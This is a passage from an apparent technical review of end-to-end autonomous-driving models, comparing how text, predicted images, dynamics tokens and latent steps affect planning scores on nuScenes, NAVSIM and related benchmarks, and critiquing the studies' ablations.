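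KE:SAI trains its model in three stages to prevent the shortcut that Zhai and colleagues found on nuScenes, where a planner continues the car's current motion and neglects the scene. In the first stage, the network learns to recognize roads and objects without being given the car's speed. In the second, it learns to plan with the speed but without target points. The third adds the target points but hides each one 91% of the time, so three quarters of the examples contain none and the model still has to rely on the images.

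This result shows that a model can reach the AlpaSim scores of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 without written reasoning, a language model or billions of parameters. It also weakens any argument that those models score well because they reason. A small network did better with careful training and a similar type of decoder, so good scores in this simulator may depend more on training and the decoder than on explanations. That fits the 2025 ablation, in which changing the decoder roughly doubled the at-fault score and adding reasoning left it unchanged.

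But the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. If KE:SAI used the target points in AlpaSim, its model received an exact indication of the route. The seven hours of AlpaSim scenes may also have adapted the model to the look of reconstructed images. Alpamayo might have done even worse without its explanations, or better with KE:SAI's training method. The reported lead is over Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, not 2 Super or 2 Edge.

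An average over about 900 scenes can also hide poor performance in the rare cases for which NVIDIA's researchers wanted reasoning. To find out whether the small model fails in those cases, researchers would need to compare it with Alpamayo scene by scene.

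## FutureSightDrive and DynVLA: predicting the coming scene before planning

Alpamayo-R1's explanation can mention construction barriers without saying where they are, so the trajectory decoder has to get the distances from the images. Zeng, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *FutureSightDrive* that this is a general fault of reasoning in words, because text compresses a scene into symbols and loses the spatial detail a planner needs, whereas a human driver pictures what is about to happen. Before planning, their model, FSDrive, generates an image of how the road will look a moment later.

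The argument is weaker than it appears, because text can contain coordinates, as EMMA's does, and the planner still receives the camera images. A better reason to predict the scene is that the current images do not directly show where a pedestrian will be when the car arrives. Tang and colleagues list this among the things language fails to preserve, along with metric geometry, occlusion and lane layout.

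### How FSDrive generates a future frame

A language model outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so Zeng and colleagues added image tokens from MoVQGAN, an existing image compressor. Its encoder divides an image into a grid and replaces each cell with a token, the number of the closest entry in a learned codebook. Its decoder turns the tokens back into pixels. FSDrive generates images one token at a time, as it does text, working row by row. Its frames measure 128 by 192 pixels. If each token covers 8 by 8 pixels, a frame takes 16 × 24 = 384 tokens, about as many as a typical written driving rationale.

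The rest of the base model, Qwen2-VL-2B, keeps its structure, and its own encoder still processes the camera images. Teaching the model to generate images took about 200,000 images, compared with about 100 million in earlier work.

During this pre-training, the model learns to build up a future scene in three steps. It first generates an image of the lane dividers, which show where the car can drive. It then generates an image of 3D boxes around other road users, and finally the full frame. With Q_l, Q_d and Q_f for the tokens of these three images, and qᵢ for the i-th token of the full frame:

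P(Q_f | Q_l, Q_d) = ∏ᵢ P(qᵢ | earlier tokens of Q_f, Q_l, Q_d)

Generating three images for every plan would be slow, so when planning, FSDrive generates only one, the future front view with the lane dividers in red and the 3D boxes drawn on it. It then generates the waypoints from the current images and the predicted frame. Zeng and colleagues call this step inverse dynamics, which means working out what action leads from one state to another. If a parked van is ten metres closer in the predicted frame, the car must have driven about ten metres. Real images contain enough information for this. In *ForgeDrive*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave their model the true future frames, and it recovered the car's path with an average error of 0.11 metres.

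The frame FSDrive predicts reflects a driving decision as well as a forecast of what others will do. The future frames used in training come from a camera on a human-driven car, so they already reflect the driver's decision. Generating such a frame in effect sets how far the car will go and in which direction, much as writing a meta-action does in EMMA. FSDrive also generates only one future, whereas Latent-CoT-Drive ties predicted outcomes to proposed actions.

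### What the predicted frame adds on nuScenes

With ego status as an input, FSDrive has an average L2 error of 0.28 metres and a collision rate of 0.10% under the ST-P3 convention. That error nearly matches the 0.29 metres that Zhai and colleagues' small network achieved without images, so this result is poor evidence that the predicted frame helps. Without ego status, FSDrive's figures are 0.53 metres and 0.17%.

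FSDrive's results also depend on the setup. *MindDriver* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from the same Alibaba group, ran FSDrive's official code on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and obtained 0.35 metres and 0.14% with ego status. This change is larger than most of the gaps between recent models on this benchmark.

The ablation is more informative. Zeng and colleagues compared four kinds of reasoning without ego status, measuring errors at exactly one, two and three seconds:

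| Reasoning before the trajectory | Average L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 m | 0.58% |
| Text | 0.97 m | 0.53% |
| Future frame, with lanes and objects described in text | 0.98 m | 0.50% |
| Future frame, with lanes and objects drawn in | 0.96 m | 0.40% |

The displacement error hardly changes, but the collision rate falls by 31% with the full visual reasoning, from 0.58% to 0.40%, and by 9% with text. nuScenes has 6,019 validation samples, so the larger drop corresponds to about 11 samples, and the advantage of drawing the lanes and objects over describing them corresponds to about six. Zeng and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

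Pre-training improved accuracy much more than generating a frame while planning did. Without pre-training, the model had an error of 1.22 metres and a collision rate of 0.67%. Pre-training on future frames alone reduced these to 1.02 metres and 0.60%, and full pre-training reduced them to the 0.98 metres and 0.58% in the first row of the table. Learning to generate scenes therefore cut the error by 0.24 metres in a model that generates none while planning. Generating the frame cut it by only another 0.02 metres. Poutine showed a similar pattern with text.

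For collisions the order is reversed, as pre-training lowers the rate by 0.09 percentage points and the visual reasoning lowers it by 0.18. If a larger test confirmed this, it would show that the predicted frame improves safety in a way that displacement error doesn't measure. The test would also need to include a model fine-tuned to generate frames but made to plan without them, as Poutine's test did with text.

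### How DynVLA compresses change into tokens

An image also contains much that a planner does not need, such as the sky and the texture of buildings. The model in *DynVLA* (Shang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts only how the scene changes.

DynVLA first trains a separate network, the dynamics tokenizer. Its encoder receives two front-camera images taken one second apart and produces eight vectors. The tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest of 64 codebook entries. Each of the resulting eight tokens takes 6 bits, so together they describe a second of change in 48 bits. A decoder then reconstructs the second image from the first image and the eight tokens. Since the decoder already has the first image, the tokens can leave out whatever stays the same. A second decoder predicts a top-down map of the scene from the same tokens, which favours tokens that describe real movement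 over changes in appearance.

One difficulty is that the camera moves too. When the gap to the vehicle in front shrinks, the ego vehicle may be moving forward or the other one backward. Shang and colleagues assign four tokens to the ego vehicle and four to everything else, with a separate codebook for each group. A small network must also calculate the car's movement from the four ego tokens alone, and training penalizes its error:

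L = ‖â − a‖²

Here a is the recorded movement and â is the calculated one. The penalty makes the ego tokens represent the car's own motion. The other four tokens can still represent some of that motion, although they have little spare capacity.

Without this separation, the encoder used only a small part of its codebook, because the decoder could reconstruct most of the second image from the first. The resulting tokens barely improved planning, raising PDMS on NAVSIM from 85.6 without reasoning to 85.8. With the separation, the score was 87.2.

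The driving model starts from Emu3, a model that handles text and images as tokens. It learns to generate 16 dynamics tokens covering the next two seconds, followed by action tokens. During training, the tokenizer extracts the correct dynamics tokens from real future images. On the road, the model has no future images, so it predicts the tokens from the current image, an image from one second earlier, the instruction and the ego state. The model scored 86.5 when predicting one second ahead and 86.6 when predicting four, both below its score for two. Shang and colleagues attribute the decline beyond two seconds to growing uncertainty about the future.

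### Dynamics tokens against words and images

Shang and colleagues compared several kinds of reasoning after supervised fine-tuning:

| Reasoning before the trajectory | PDMS | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 0.20 s |
| Scene description | 85.3 | 3.04 s |
| Meta-action | 86.0 | 0.43 s |
| Future image | 86.3 | 2.29 s |
| Optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel) | 86.4 | 2.29 s |
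| Dynamics tokens | 87.2 | 0.37 s |

Planning with dynamics tokens is much faster than planning with a generated image because the model writes only 16 of these tokens. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 69 metres while the model generates an image and plans, but 11 metres with dynamics tokens. The 0.9-point lead in score over future images is less certain than the time saving because the comparison does not include the variation between training runs.

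The comparison with text is also narrow. Shang and colleagues found that dynamics tokens outperform two simple kinds of text, but they did not test a fuller rationale like EMMA's or a causal explanation like Alpamayo's.

Reinforcement learning increased the benefit of the tokens. After GRPO with PDMS as the main reward, the model scored 91.7 with the tokens and 88.7 without them, widening the gap from 1.6 points to 3.0. With Qwen2.5-VL, the gap grew from 1.3 to 2.6. In AdaThinkDrive, by contrast, reinforcement learning almost eliminated the benefit of always writing out the reasoning.

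The gain after reinforcement learning came from the car staying on the drivable area more often (98.7% with the tokens against 96.7% without) and making more progress. The collision score was 98.6 with and without the tokens, and the time-to-collision score was nearly the same. Staying on the road more often makes driving safer, but these results don't show that predicting other road users' movements helped the car avoid collisions.

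In closed-loop simulation on Bench2Drive, DynVLA had a driving score of 88.34 and completed 72.7% of routes successfully, compared with 85.07 and 67.3% for SimLingo. Shang and colleagues did not test DynVLA without its tokens on this benchmark, so its lead may come from other differences between the models.

### What a predicted picture can hide

FSDrive's predicted frames scored 10.1 on Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, slightly better than the best specialized generator in its comparison. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, so a set of frames could score well even if a pedestrian were missing from one of them. An engineer can check for such an omission by looking at the frame.

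FSDrive's resolution is so low that its predicted frames could easily omit the pedestrian. If the camera covers 70 degrees, a person 30 metres away is about two pixels wide and eight pixels tall. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes FSDrive frames, predicted half a second ahead, in which objects lose their shape, but these examples were chosen to show the advantages of a rival model. FSDrive also predicts only the front view, so its frames don't show a vehicle coming up from behind to overtake.

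Zhang and colleagues add that image reasoning gives a model no guidance about which objects matter. Their model, MindDriver, first writes an analysis of the risks and then generates the frame. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for how closely the whole generated frame matches the real one, so a small but important object may still have little effect on the reward.

DynVLA's tokens need a decoder before anyone can inspect them. That decoder also receives the current image, so the buildings and road can look right even when the tokens are wrong. When Shang and colleagues decoded tokens from one scene in another, the vehicles in the resulting pictures moved as they had in the first scene, which shows that the tokens represent motion. But the experiment produced only pictures and maps, not trajectories, so it does not show that the planner uses the tokens in the same way.

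Neither group tested whether changing only the predicted scene would change the trajectory. Zeng and colleagues came closest by giving FSDrive the correct navigation instruction while it generated the frame and a wrong one while it planned. In their examples, the trajectory stayed close to the human driver's, whereas without the frame a wrong instruction led the car off course. This suggests the frame influenced the plan, but they show only a few examples, and they changed the instruction rather than the frame.

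DynVLA's failures are harder to interpret. In some, the model wrongly predicts that the vehicle ahead will keep moving, and plans to follow it. The wrong prediction may have caused the wrong plan, or both may come from misreading the images.

### Replacing the predicted future

A planner called ForeDrive has undergone the missing test. It contains no language model and predicts future scenes as vectors, which a diffusion planner uses together with the current image. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ForeDrive*, kept a trained version fixed and changed only the predicted future, across 12,147 NAVSIM scenes:

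| Future given to the planner | PDMS |
|---|---|
| The model's own prediction | 89.4 |
| The true future | 89.6 |
| The prediction with its time steps shuffled | 89.4 |
| The prediction with three quarters of its tokens removed | 89.0 |
| None | 88.0 |
| The present scene, repeated | 87.0 |
| The prediction from another scene | 87.0 |

ForeDrive planned worse with a wrong prediction of the future than with none, so its plans depend on what the prediction contains. Removing the predicted future mainly reduced progress, while substituting one from another scene lowered the collision and time-to-collision scores. A planner that relies on its predictions can therefore become more dangerous when they are wrong.

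However, the dependence is limited. Substituting a future from another scene lowered the score by only 2.4 points, and reordering the time steps made no difference. Some substituted futures may also have been impossible in their new scene, which would weaken the test under Tang and colleagues' first condition. The result can't be applied directly to FSDrive or DynVLA, because ForeDrive uses a purpose-built component to feed its predictions to the planner.

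More accurate predictions did not necessarily produce better plans. When Wang and colleagues trained ForeDrive's prediction network separately and then froze it, its forecasts were closer to the real future than the final model's, but its PDMS was lower, at 87.9 compared with 89.9.

FSDrive and DynVLA generate the scene before the action, which may not be the best order. ForgeDrive builds its plan step by step and can generate either the action or the image first at each step. Generating the action first gave an EPDMS of 90.3, compared with 89.9 for generating the image first, and the advantage was larger on hard scenes. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to errors in the generated image that carry over into the action. When they prevented the action from using the unfinished image at all, the score fell to 89.2, so even a rough representation of the future helps the model. *SilentWAM* (2026)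 plans from such a representation without generating the frame, which saves computation but leaves no image for an engineer to check.

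## Latent-CoT-Drive: reasoning in proposed actions and predicted outcomes

FSDrive and DynVLA predict only one future before they plan, whereas a driver waiting to merge compares several, such as what will happen if they go now or let a van past. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) builds this comparison into the chain of thought of a model called Latent-CoT-Drive (LCDrive). The model proposes one second of driving, predicts where the other road users will be, and repeats these two steps until it has covered five seconds. It produces two of these five-second sequences, without using words, before it outputs a trajectory.

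### Proposals and outcomes

Like AutoVLA, LCDrive outputs its trajectory as action tokens. Its codebook has 1,024 movements, each lasting a tenth of a second, so a 6.4-second trajectory takes 64 tokens. The proposals use the same codebook, so each one is a draft of part of the trajectory and doesn't need to be translated from language into motion.

After each second of a proposal, the model adds two vectors that represent the predicted outcome. A small network computes them from the language model's internal state. They summarize the positions and movements of up to 64 nearby road users during that second, relative to where the proposal would put the car. They do not cover lanes or traffic lights, for which the model still depends on the camera images.

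With W for an outcome and A for a second of proposed driving, the whole sequence is

images, ego history, W₀, A₁, W₁, … A₅, W₅, A′₁, W′₁, … A′₅, W′₅, trajectory

W₀ describes the second that has just passed, which the model estimates from the images. The primes mark the second proposal, which the model generates conditioned on the first. Each step takes 12 tokens, so two proposals of five steps take 120.

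### One merge, two proposals

Suppose the car is on a slip road at 20 metres per second. In the lane it has to join, a van is 10 metres behind and travelling at 23 metres per second. In proposal A, the car holds its speed and moves across during the third second. In proposal B, it slows to 16 metres per second over two seconds and moves across during the fourth. The scene and its numbers are invented, but the steps are LCDrive's. The table gives the van's position relative to the car, with negative numbers for a van that is behind:

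| Time | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Now | −10 m | −10 m |
| 1 s | −7 m | −6 m |
| 2 s | −4 m | 0 m |
| 3 s | −1 m | +7 m |
| 4 s | +2 m | +14 m |
| 5 s | +5 m | +21 m |

In proposal A, the car enters the lane when the van is beside it. In proposal B, the van has passed and the gap is growing.

The model stores each of these outcomes as a pair of vectors, without an explicit distance. No component scores the two proposals and picks the better one. The trajectory tokens can attend to both proposals and their outcomes, and the network has to learn during training that A ends badly. The final trajectory may follow B or neither proposal.

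### A supervised start from recorded futures

Tan and colleagues first trained a model to output trajectories without reasoning. They then used a frozen copy of such a model to sample two trajectories for each training scene and cut them into one-second blocks to serve as example proposals.

To make the outcome that matches each proposal, the researchers took the recorded movements of the other road users and recalculated them relative to where the proposal would put the car. An encoder turned the results into the target vectors. The training loss adds the squared distance between predicted and target outcomes to the usual penalty for wrong action tokens in the proposals and the final trajectory.

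The other road users in these targets follow their recorded paths whatever the car proposes. If the human driver in the merging scene let the van past, then in the target for proposal A the van drives on through the space the car is entering, although a real van driver might have braked. LCDrive therefore learns how its own movement would change the view, but the targets contain no examples of other drivers responding to the car's proposal.

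### Reinforcement learning

In the last stage, the model generates its own proposals and predicted outcomes, and GRPO compares eight complete answers for each scene. The reward is the negative ADE between the final trajectory and the recorded drive. Training reinforces the action tokens in both the proposals and the final trajectory, so the proposals no longer have to imitate the frozen model and can change to improve the final trajectory.

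In this stage, the model continues from its own predicted outcomes. Tan and colleagues call this closed-loop, although the car does not move in a simulator and its cameras never record the results of its actions. The reward has no term for collisions, and it penalizes even a safe merge ahead of the van if the human driver waited.

### Trajectory quality

The test used 23,758 clips from NVIDIA's open driving dataset. About 30% are general driving, and the rest are spread evenly over 14 specific situations such as merging and cut-ins. The figures are averages over six sampled trajectories per clip, compared with recorded drives:

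| Model | Error (ADE) | Left the road within 5 s | Collision within 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 1.762 m | 5.28% | 2.21% |
| Reasoning text | 1.650 m | 3.01% | 0.91% |
| LCDrive before reinforcement learning | 1.668 m | 3.54% | 1.59% |
| LCDrive | 1.626 m | 3.29% | 0.84% |

LCDrive clearly outperforms the model without reasoning, especially on collisions. But it also had extra training that the baseline did not, on targets that showed where other road users are and how they move. As with EMMA and Poutine, that training alone may account for some of the gain. Tan and colleagues did not test a model that learned to predict outcomes but planned without using those predictions.

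LCDrive performs about as well as the model that reasons in text. Each model leads on three of the six measures in the full comparison, and the number of clips with a collision within five seconds differs by about 16. The text model has the architecture of Alpamayo-R1 and was trained on more than 100 times as much driving data, so roughly matching it is a good result for LCDrive.

The text model has a lower error than LCDrive in nine of the paper's 15 scenarios, although Tan and colleagues write that LCDrive's error is lower in every one. Both models average about 1.78 metres over the 14 specific situations, so LCDrive's overall lead comes from general driving, where its error is 1.17 metres against 1.43. LCDrive is slightly better at merging (2.09 metres against 2.17), but its error is half a metre larger than the text model's when another vehicle cuts in, where predicting what other vehicles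 will do ought to help most.

### Gain from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning nearly halved LCDrive's collision rate and reduced its error by four centimetres. To find out whether a model without reasoning would gain as much, Tan and colleagues ran a second comparison in which both models received true information about other road users:

| Model with true information | ADE before | ADE after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
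|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present positions only, no reasoning | 1.393 m | 1.397 m | 1.20% | 1.71% |
| Proposals with true outcomes | 1.268 m | 1.197 m | 0.91% | 0.87% |

Only the model with proposals improved. However, true outcomes include the real future movements of the other vehicles, so this model may have learned to rely on information that a car does not have while driving. The paper also concludes that LCDrive gains more from reinforcement learning than a text model does, but it does not report a text model's results both before and after that stage.

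In the first row of this table, the model was given the exact current positions of other road users and did no reasoning. Its error was 1.393 metres, far below LCDrive's 1.626. Better perception would apparently help this model more than its chain of thought does.

### Speed

Tan and colleagues describe LCDrive as faster than reasoning in text, but they counted tokens and did not time the models. LCDrive uses 120 tokens by default, while the text model's explanations average 72, so LCDrive is slower if each token takes about the same time. Shorter versions with one or two steps per proposal use 24 or 48 tokens and still beat the model without reasoning. However, the researchers tested these versions only with true outcomes, so how well the shorter versions plan from their own predictions is unknown.

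Developers can also make reasoning in words faster without removing the words, as Dinh and Khan did for Alpamayo.

### Supervising latent steps with geometry and motion

Recorded movements supply the targets for LCDrive's latent steps, so those steps have a fixed meaning. The earlier method Coconut, which *GeoVLDrive* (2026) counts among the origins of this family, feeds a language model's internal vectors back to it as the next step. If training supervises only the final answer, nothing determines what such vectors should represent.

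*LaST-VLA* generates 48 latent vectors before the waypoints. During training, 12 of them must help reproduce the features of VGGT, a network that recovers 3D geometry from images. The other 36 must help reproduce the features of Cosmos, a video prediction model, over short, medium and long periods. *LaST-VLA* saves computation because it doesn't have to generate depth maps or future frames.

For the first part of training, a mask also stops the waypoints from attending to the camera images. In the notation of the background section, the visual part of x can then reach the trajectory only through c, so the network has to learn to use its latent steps. The mask is removed later because the planner also needs fine visual detail. Training with this temporary mask raised PDMS from 90.4 to 91.3.

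The matched comparison, after reinforcement learning on NAVSIM, is:

| Reasoning before the trajectory | PDMS | Stayed on the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 94.3 |
| Text | 87.2 | 94.0 |
| Latent, unsupervised | 89.8 | 96.8 |
| Latent, supervised | 91.3 | 97.9 |

Unsupervised latent steps beat text by 2.6 points in *LaST-VLA*, so the paper's conclusion that leaving them unsupervised degrades planning is true only in comparison with the supervised version. Their score also kept swinging late in training. The two teachers overlap, since geometry alone gave 91.0 and motion alone 90.9. Most of the gain over text comes from staying on the road and making more progress, as it did for DynVLA's tokens. *LaST-VLA* gives no running times.

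The baseline is somewhat questionable. AdaThinkDrive, which started from the same eight-billion-parameter model, scored 88.3 on NAVSIM after reinforcement learning without writing any reasoning, 2.3 points above Latent-CoT-Drive's corresponding baseline. Differences in training can evidently change the score as much as the form of reasoning does. These two studies illustrate why Tang and colleagues decline to rank methods across incompatible protocols.

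### OneVL: latents that a decoder can turn into words and pictures

Lu, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xiaomi OneVL* that earlier latent methods fell short because they compressed only language, which is already an abstraction of the scene. Their model, OneVL, has a few latent positions for language and a few for vision. It is trained with two decoders that it doesn't need for driving. One reconstructs a written rationale from the language latents, and the other uses the vision latents to predict the camera view half a second and one second ahead.

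OneVL also saves time in a way that LCDrive can't, by processing all its latent positions in one pass instead of generating them one after another. It can do this because the positions are fixed placeholders in the prompt. The drawback is that no latent step can use the finished result of an earlier one, whereas LCDrive's second proposal can use its first.

The project page, Xiaomi's *OneVL*, gives results for three versions of the same four-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks, with the time per plan in brackets:

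| Benchmark and measure | No reasoning | Reasoning text | OneVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, PDMS (higher is better) | 87.47 (4.49 s) | 88.29 (6.58 s) | 88.84 (4.46 s) |
| ROADWork, ADE in pixels | 15.98 (4.74 s) | 13.18 (10.74 s) | 12.49 (4.71 s) |
| Impromptu, ADE | 1.46 m (4.24 s) | 1.42 m (6.84 s) | 1.34 m (4.02 s) |
| APR1, ADE | 3.27 m (3.06 s) | 2.99 m (3.51 s) | 2.62 m (3.23 s) |

OneVL comes first on all four and runs at about the same speed as the model that doesn't reason. Xiaomi does not report how much scores vary between training runs, so the consistency of the lead is more persuasive than any single margin.

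Removing the decoder that predicts images lowered the NAVSIM score to 87.97, below the score for reasoning in text. Removing the decoder that reconstructs words lowered it only to 88.53, so physical supervision helped more than language supervision, as in *LaST-VLA*. The order of training mattered far more than either decoder, since training everything at once lowered the score to 67.13.

Three earlier latent methods, including Coconut, scored between 83.92 and 84.84 on NAVSIM, worse than using no reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with *LaST-VLA*, where even unsupervised latents were a clear improvement. *LaST-VLA* measured its models after reinforcement learning, which may have improved latents that were poor after supervised training, but neither study tests this.

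OneVL still takes 4.46 seconds per plan on NAVSIM, which is too slow to use, because it writes its waypoints as text. A variant that computes them directly takes 0.24 seconds but scores 86.83, lower than the slow model scores without reasoning. Replacing the text waypoints saved more than four seconds per plan, compared with about two from dropping the written rationale.

### Short codes for decisions

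*ColaVLA* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) saves time differently, by reducing the reasoning to choosing a manoeuvre. This takes two passes through the network. The first processes the whole scene, after which a small network keeps the 256 most relevant of 1,200 visual tokens. The second combines these tokens with a set of learned vectors, one for each manoeuvre, such as an unprotected left turn or hard braking, and the model chooses one. A third pass turns the chosen manoeuvre into a trajectory, starting with the endpoint and then filling in the points between.

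On nuScenes, this reasoning reduced average L2 error from 32.2 to 30.4 centimetres, but this means little because a network that receives no images does about as well on that benchmark. On the same processor, ColaVLA took 727 milliseconds per plan, while two models that reason in text took about 3,720 milliseconds. Those two models are not versions of ColaVLA, so other design choices may explain part of the difference in speed.

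Peng and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that turns nuScenes scenes into imminent collisions and awards up to five points for avoiding them or reducing the impact. ColaVLA scored 3.48. In a separate comparison of planners, with reasoning switched off, it scored 1.50 using its own planner. If nothing else differed, latent reasoning more than doubled the score in dangerous scenes, which would be far stronger evidence for safety than the nuScenes result. But they did not design the comparison to test reasoning, and the full model's reported results are inconsistent, with a score of 3.16 and a collision rate of 42.5% in the text but 3.48 and 36.8% in the table.

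*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, uses readable codes. Its model writes two to six tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a flow-matching decoder then generates the trajectory. For a right turn with a pedestrian nearby, the tokens might be RIGHT_TURN_PREPARE, DECELERATE and HAZARD_YIELD. Software derives the manoeuvre in each training label from the recorded path, and several vision-language models then suggest reasons for it. Like Poutine's explanations, these reasons are guesses made with knowledge of what the driver did.

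XPeng compared four versions with the same image encoder and trajectory decoder. The third also uses compact tokens, but its labels don't pair each action with a reason:

| Measure over 6 seconds | No reasoning | Reasoning text | Compact tokens without reasons | XCoT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General driving, average forward error | 1.65 m | 1.44 m | 1.37 m | 1.32 m |
| General driving, average sideways error | 0.26 m | 0.28 m | 0.25 m | 0.22 m |
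| Lane changes, final sideways error | 1.62 m | 0.77 m | 0.71 m | 0.65 m |

In lane changes, every form of reasoning more than halves the final sideways error, with only small differences between the forms. The improvement probably comes from stating that the car will change lanes, as a meta-action does in EMMA. A second experiment in the paper casts doubt on the size of the effect, because the tokens alone reduced the same error only to 1.21 metres. The paper describes the two sets of test scenes as different, but the model without reasoning has identical results on both to four decimal places.

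The time saving is easier to believe because so few tokens are involved. Each token takes 3.25 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre processor, so six tokens add about 20 milliseconds, while 80 tokens of text add 260. XPeng plans 12 times a second, which leaves 83 milliseconds per plan. It estimates that XCoT-VLA needs 39 to 66 milliseconds to process the input and generate its tokens, excluding the rest of the driving system. All the accuracy results are open-loop, and XPeng has not yet published results for the reinforcement-learning stage it describes.

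### What the latent steps carry

Tang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome nobody can read may still be worth having if it prevents collisions. That is reasonable, but it changes how engineers have to establish safety. They can check a sentence about a cyclist against the camera image, but with LCDrive's outcome vectors they can only test how the car drives. They will notice a missing cyclist only if the omission makes the car drive badly during a test.

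Only part of LCDrive's reasoning is readable. The proposals decode into paths that an engineer can draw on a map, so we can see that the model proposed pulling out in front of the van. But the outcome vectors have no decoder, so no one can see why the model rejected that proposal. For their illustrations, Tan and colleagues drew the true outcomes that they had given to a version of the model, and no one has shown what the model's own predictions contain.

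The researchers did measure how far the final trajectory was from the proposals, again with true outcomes. After reinforcement learning, it was on average 0.58 metres from the nearer proposal, which they take as a sign that the model uses its proposals. But the two proposals were only 0.35 metres apart, compared with about eight metres in the invented merge above. On average, LCDrive drafts two similar paths and outputs a third that is farther from both than they are from each other. This looks more like refining one plan than choosing between alternatives, although the average may hide a few scenes with a real choice.

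True outcomes reduced the error from 1.668 to 1.268 metres before reinforcement learning, so the trajectory can respond to these vectors when they contain good information. This doesn't show whether it relies on the model's own, less accurate predictions. After reinforcement learning, the collision rate was about the same with predicted outcomes (0.84%) as with true ones (0.87%), which is odd if the outcomes are what help the car avoid collisions.

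LaST-VLA provides indirect evidence of what its latents carry. In a model of the same design trained to answer questions about driving scenes, supervised latents raised accuracy on which way a vehicle is facing from 45% to 70%, and on how a road user is moving from 74% to 81%. The latents can therefore carry geometry and motion, but because this model was trained separately for a different task, the results do not show what they carry when the model plans a path.

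OneVL offers the most direct way to read the latents, because its decoders can be switched back on to produce an explanation. According to Xiaomi's model card, the decoded text names the correct meta-action 71.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for reasoning that the model writes out. But the language decoder also receives camera image features, so it could describe the scene sensibly even if the latents contained nothing. A comparison with blank or swapped latents could rule this out, but Xiaomi doesn't report one.

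Wang and colleagues replaced a latent step in ForeDrive with a wrong one to see whether the car would change course, but none of these five studies ran such a test. In LCDrive, an experimenter could swap the predicted outcomes of the two proposals, so that pulling out in front of the van appears safe and waiting appears dangerous. XCoT-VLA would be even easier to test because its tokens have names. An experimenter could replace HAZARD_YIELD with KEEP_SPEED, leave the images unchanged, and see whether the car still slows down for the pedestrian.

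## The DriveMind experiment: training the same planner with and without reasoning

When researchers compare a model that reasons with one that doesn't, the two often differ in other ways, such as their training data or an early training stage. Song and colleagues built the DriveMind dataset to avoid this problem. Each sample keeps the images, the reasoning text and the data about the car's motion in separate blocks, so the researchers could train the same base model repeatedly, leave out a different block each time, and compare the scores.

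### A dataset with removable parts

DriveMind contains about 50,000 samples from nuPlan's recorded drives and covers 61 types of scene. To keep common types from crowding out rare ones, Song and colleagues sampled each type in proportion to the square root of the number of recordings it had. A type with 100 times as many recordings as another therefore supplies only ten times as many samples.

The model receives a text prompt and eight camera images taken at the same moment. The prompt gives the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and a target point on the route ahead. The model writes its reasoning, then a position and velocity at 0.2-second intervals for the next three seconds.

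GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning examples. Software first took the lanes, traffic lights and all objects within 20 metres from nuPlan's annotations, so GPT-4.1 did not have to locate anything. GPT-4.1 described each object from a cropped image and judged whether it was a threat. For the final driving decision, it also received the path the human driver then took, with an instruction to write as if predicting the path.

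Reviewers checked about 5,000 samples and rejected two, a far smaller share than for AutoVLA's explanations. The exact scene data probably helped GPT-4.1, but text written to justify a known path is also likely to look plausible to a reviewer.

The reasoning examples sometimes rely on the car's own motion. In Song and colleagues' published sample, the reasoning from GPT-4.1 uses "recent velocity changes" to predict a gentle left curve. Withholding the ego history may therefore weaken the model's reasoning as well as its trajectory.

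### Scores with each part removed

Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, at seven billion parameters, on each version of the data. They tested the results on 200 nuPlan scenarios for each of 14 types. In the closed-loop test, other road users repeated their recorded movements. The table gives the results at three seconds, with scores out of 100:

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
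|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| With reasoning, no history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| With reasoning, no history or ego state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| With reasoning, no history, ego state or navigation | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |
| Before fine-tuning | 31.50 | 36.99 | 9.87% |

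Reasoning made no meaningful difference to either score. The collision rate was 0.4 percentage points lower with reasoning, but that is a difference of at most about 11 scenarios, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

The model that never received an image did as well as the others. The same happened with a second base model, LLaVA-1.6. Its blind version scored 92.87 in closed loop with 2.09% collisions, and its reasoning version scored 91.32 with 3.05%. The reasoning version also did no better than the blind one in the scenes that Song and colleagues class as hard, such as turns and lane changes, scoring 88.56 in closed loop against 88.84.

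The blind model scored 95.06 even in scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross. It cannot detect the pedestrian, but the prompt shows that the car is hardly moving, and a waiting car will usually still be waiting a moment later.

Based on these results, the researchers propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that the model plans the trajectory mainly from the ego state, history and navigation data, and largely ignores both the images and its own reasoning. Under this hypothesis, the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the trajectory.

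To check whether learning both tasks together had caused the disconnect, the researchers also trained a model in two steps, first to write reasoning and then to plan from the text it had written. It scored 91.64 in open loop and 49.61 without the motion and navigation data.

The large drop when these data are missing is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems. Because all eight images come from one moment, they don't show how fast the car is going. A car at 5 metres per second travels 15 metres in three seconds, and one at 15 metres per second travels 45. Even a model that reasoned perfectly about the scene would have to guess the car's speed.

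### Reinforcement learning

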